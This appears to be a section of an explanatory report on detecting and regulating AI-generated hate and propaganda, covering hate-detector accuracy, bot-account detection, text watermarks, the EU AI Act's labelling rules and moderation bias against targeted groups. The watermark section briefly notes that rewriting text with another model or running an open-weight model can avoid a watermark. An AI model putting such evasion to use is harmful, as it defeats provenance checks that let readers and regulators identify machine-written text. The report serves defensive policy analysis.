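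Nearly half of the texts in HateBench were hateful, which is far more than on an ordinary platform. The published scores imply that TweetHate caught 81% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one post in a hundred were hateful, TweetHate would flag 81 hateful posts and about 840 harmless ones out of 10,000. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because every harmless text in the test was about one of the 34 groups and most posts are not. Most of the errors would occur on posts that discuss those groups.

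A hate detector will also miss a calm lie, and no platform moderates the websites that CopyCop owns.

### What the platforms' rules cover

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, searched the policies, help pages and official blogs of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they handle AI-generated content. Most of those applied their existing rules to it or addressed disclosure. Some restricted earning money from AI-generated posts, and some described safeguards on their own AI tools, the kind of rule relevant to a chatbot like Grok.

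A ban on hate speech applies whether a person or a machine wrote it, so platforms without a specific rule on machine-written hate aren't necessarily more tolerant of it. Enforcement matters more than the wording of the rules. TikTok removed most of the AI-generated antisemitic posts in CyberWell's sample, while X left most of them up.

### From single posts to whole accounts

Platforms can also look for accounts that post machine-written text, whatever its subject. Short posts give a detector little evidence, and realistic training examples are scarce. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, made their own examples by imitating real people.

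The team, from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and Indiana University, collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. One model wrote a short profile of each user based on their old messages. The researchers then gave a second model the profile and a discussion the user had joined, and it wrote a reply in the user's place. In half of the conditions, they also gave it the user's replies in similar discussions. They trained detectors on the pairs of real and imitated messages.

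They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written message higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The best detector scored 0.969 on new messages from their own collection. On messages from real Twitter bots that another team had identified in 2023, the best score was 0.722, though detectors not trained on the imitations scored even lower.

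Averaging the scores of all an account's messages raised the best result on the real bots to 0.989, and 20 messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Averaging helps because a clue too weak to classify a single post becomes convincing when it recurs across many. An operator could respond by using more accounts and posting less from each, but would then have to maintain them all.

The result on real bots probably overstates how well the method would detect today's bots. The other team had found its bots because their messages revealed what they were, and those bots predate the current models. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text from the larger of their two models was harder to detect. Their method doesn't depend on how someone got the text, so it could catch an uncensored model's output. However, it identifies machine writing rather than hate or falsehood, so it would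 also flag a person who uses a chatbot to write in a second language.

### Watermarks

A watermark builds the evidence of machine authorship into the text. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", at every step, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count. In n tokens of human text, about half are green by chance, so the strength of the evidence is:

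z = (green tokens − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose that about 65% of the tokens in watermarked text are green. A text of 200 tokens would then have 130 green ones and a z-score of 4.2, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach by luck. A post of 50 tokens with 33 green ones has a z-score of only 2.3, and about one human post in 60 would match it, which is too many for a platform with millions of posts a day to act on the score.

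The European Union's voluntary code of practice for marking AI content exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Most hateful posts are far shorter. The code generally requires two kinds of marking but accepts one for free-form text, which loses its metadata (a hidden record of a file's origin) when someone copies and pastes it. Companies that sign must offer a way to check for their marks, but the code restricts the less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists, according to another law firm, PLMJ. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to test a suspicious article.

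A jailbreak wouldn't remove a watermark, because the software running the model adds it whatever the text is about. Rewriting the text with another model might remove it. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

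According to Gao and colleagues, China is the only country whose national rules require labels on all kinds of AI-generated content in public online spaces. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. An older California law does cover some written posts, because it forbids people to use a bot to influence a vote or a sale while hiding that it is a bot.

| Place | Applies from | Covers text? | Duties of platforms |
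|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026, or December for marking by older systems | Yes | None under Article 50 |
| China | September 2025 | Yes | Check for marks and label posts |
| California | August 2026 | No | Show origin data from 2027, for large platforms |

The EU's text rule has a large exemption. A publisher needs no label if a competent person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check doesn't count as a review. The exemption lets a newspaper use a model without labelling every article, but it also lets a partisan editor leave the label off a slanted article after carefully approving it.

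Hateful text from an uncensored model can reach a reader without anyone having a duty to mark it as AI-generated. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply to complete AI systems, so they don't cover a developer who releases only a model. They also don't cover a private individual who posts the output on social media for personal reasons, or the platform that displays it. The Commission only encourages model developers and platforms to help.

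The guidelines extend the labelling duty to organisations outside the EU that direct their output at people inside it, so CopyCop would have to label a fake German newspaper full of unreviewed political articles. But its operators invent journalists to hide where the articles come from, and a label would defeat that purpose. To penalise them, a regulator would have to identify them and collect a fine in Russia. Enforcement would be easier against a permissive chatbot with a company and paying customers in Europe.

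According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, but this doesn't prove that they break the law, because they can comply with it in other ways. The signatories mostly run guarded chatbots or use AI in ordinary business, and the code will probably make honest uses easier to recognise than dishonest ones. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that transparency alone can't deal with the wider threats to European democracies, including foreign interference.

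### Search engines and crawlers

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have covered "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines write them. A related rule covers buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation, as seems to have happened to CGS.org. Google can rank offending pages lower or remove them. It reported that the changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but outsiders can't check the figure because Google did not publish the underlying data.

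These measures apply however the content was produced, but they work better against the egg-recipe kind of spam than against propaganda. CopyCop's targeted stories reach readers through influencers, who post the link directly. Demotion also requires better pages to rank first, which a data void lacks.

Removing whole sites solves that problem for identified sites. A search engine or chatbot company can exclude every domain on a list, much as developers do when they filter training data. But lists always lag behind new sites. A domain costs a few dollars, and CopyCop's operators began replacing their exposed sites within days. Excluding sites also doesn't remove a false story that a respectable outlet or a Wikipedia article has repeated.

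### Who pays for the mistakes

Members of the groups under attack are among the most likely to have posts removed because of a hate detector. Shen and colleagues masked one word at a time to see which words changed the detectors' scores most. The most influential word for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate was "gay", ahead of insults such as "inferior". Perspective's F1 score on machine-written text was 0.933 for Christians and 0.667 for gay people.

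Becker and colleagues got a more extreme result. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. One text that detectors wrongly flagged began, "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The problem did not appear when the team reran the test on the original study's results, and they attributed it to their thresholds, which they had set to give the best overall score. A platform that tuned its detector the same way could remove a large amount of one group's speech while its average accuracy still looked good.

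Moderation is still uneven when a newer language model does it. The model that labelled answers for the replication scored 0.959 on texts about Christians but about 0.76 on texts about Black or Asian people.

AI-text detectors can mistake human writing for a model's. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, whose simpler vocabulary is easier for a model to predict. Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then, but Epoch AI tested them on writing by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so its results are weak evidence about people still learning English. A search engine that demoted every flagged page would risk hiding some of these learners' work, which is a good reason to judge pages by their usefulness instead.

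Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose using their detector for automatic bans because it can mistake real people for bots. They want a person to review any penalty. Review takes a lot of work when false alarms outnumber real cases, and it requires moderators who know the language and can tell a slur from a joke between friends. Such moderators are hardest to find in small languages, where chatbots' safeguards are also often weakest.
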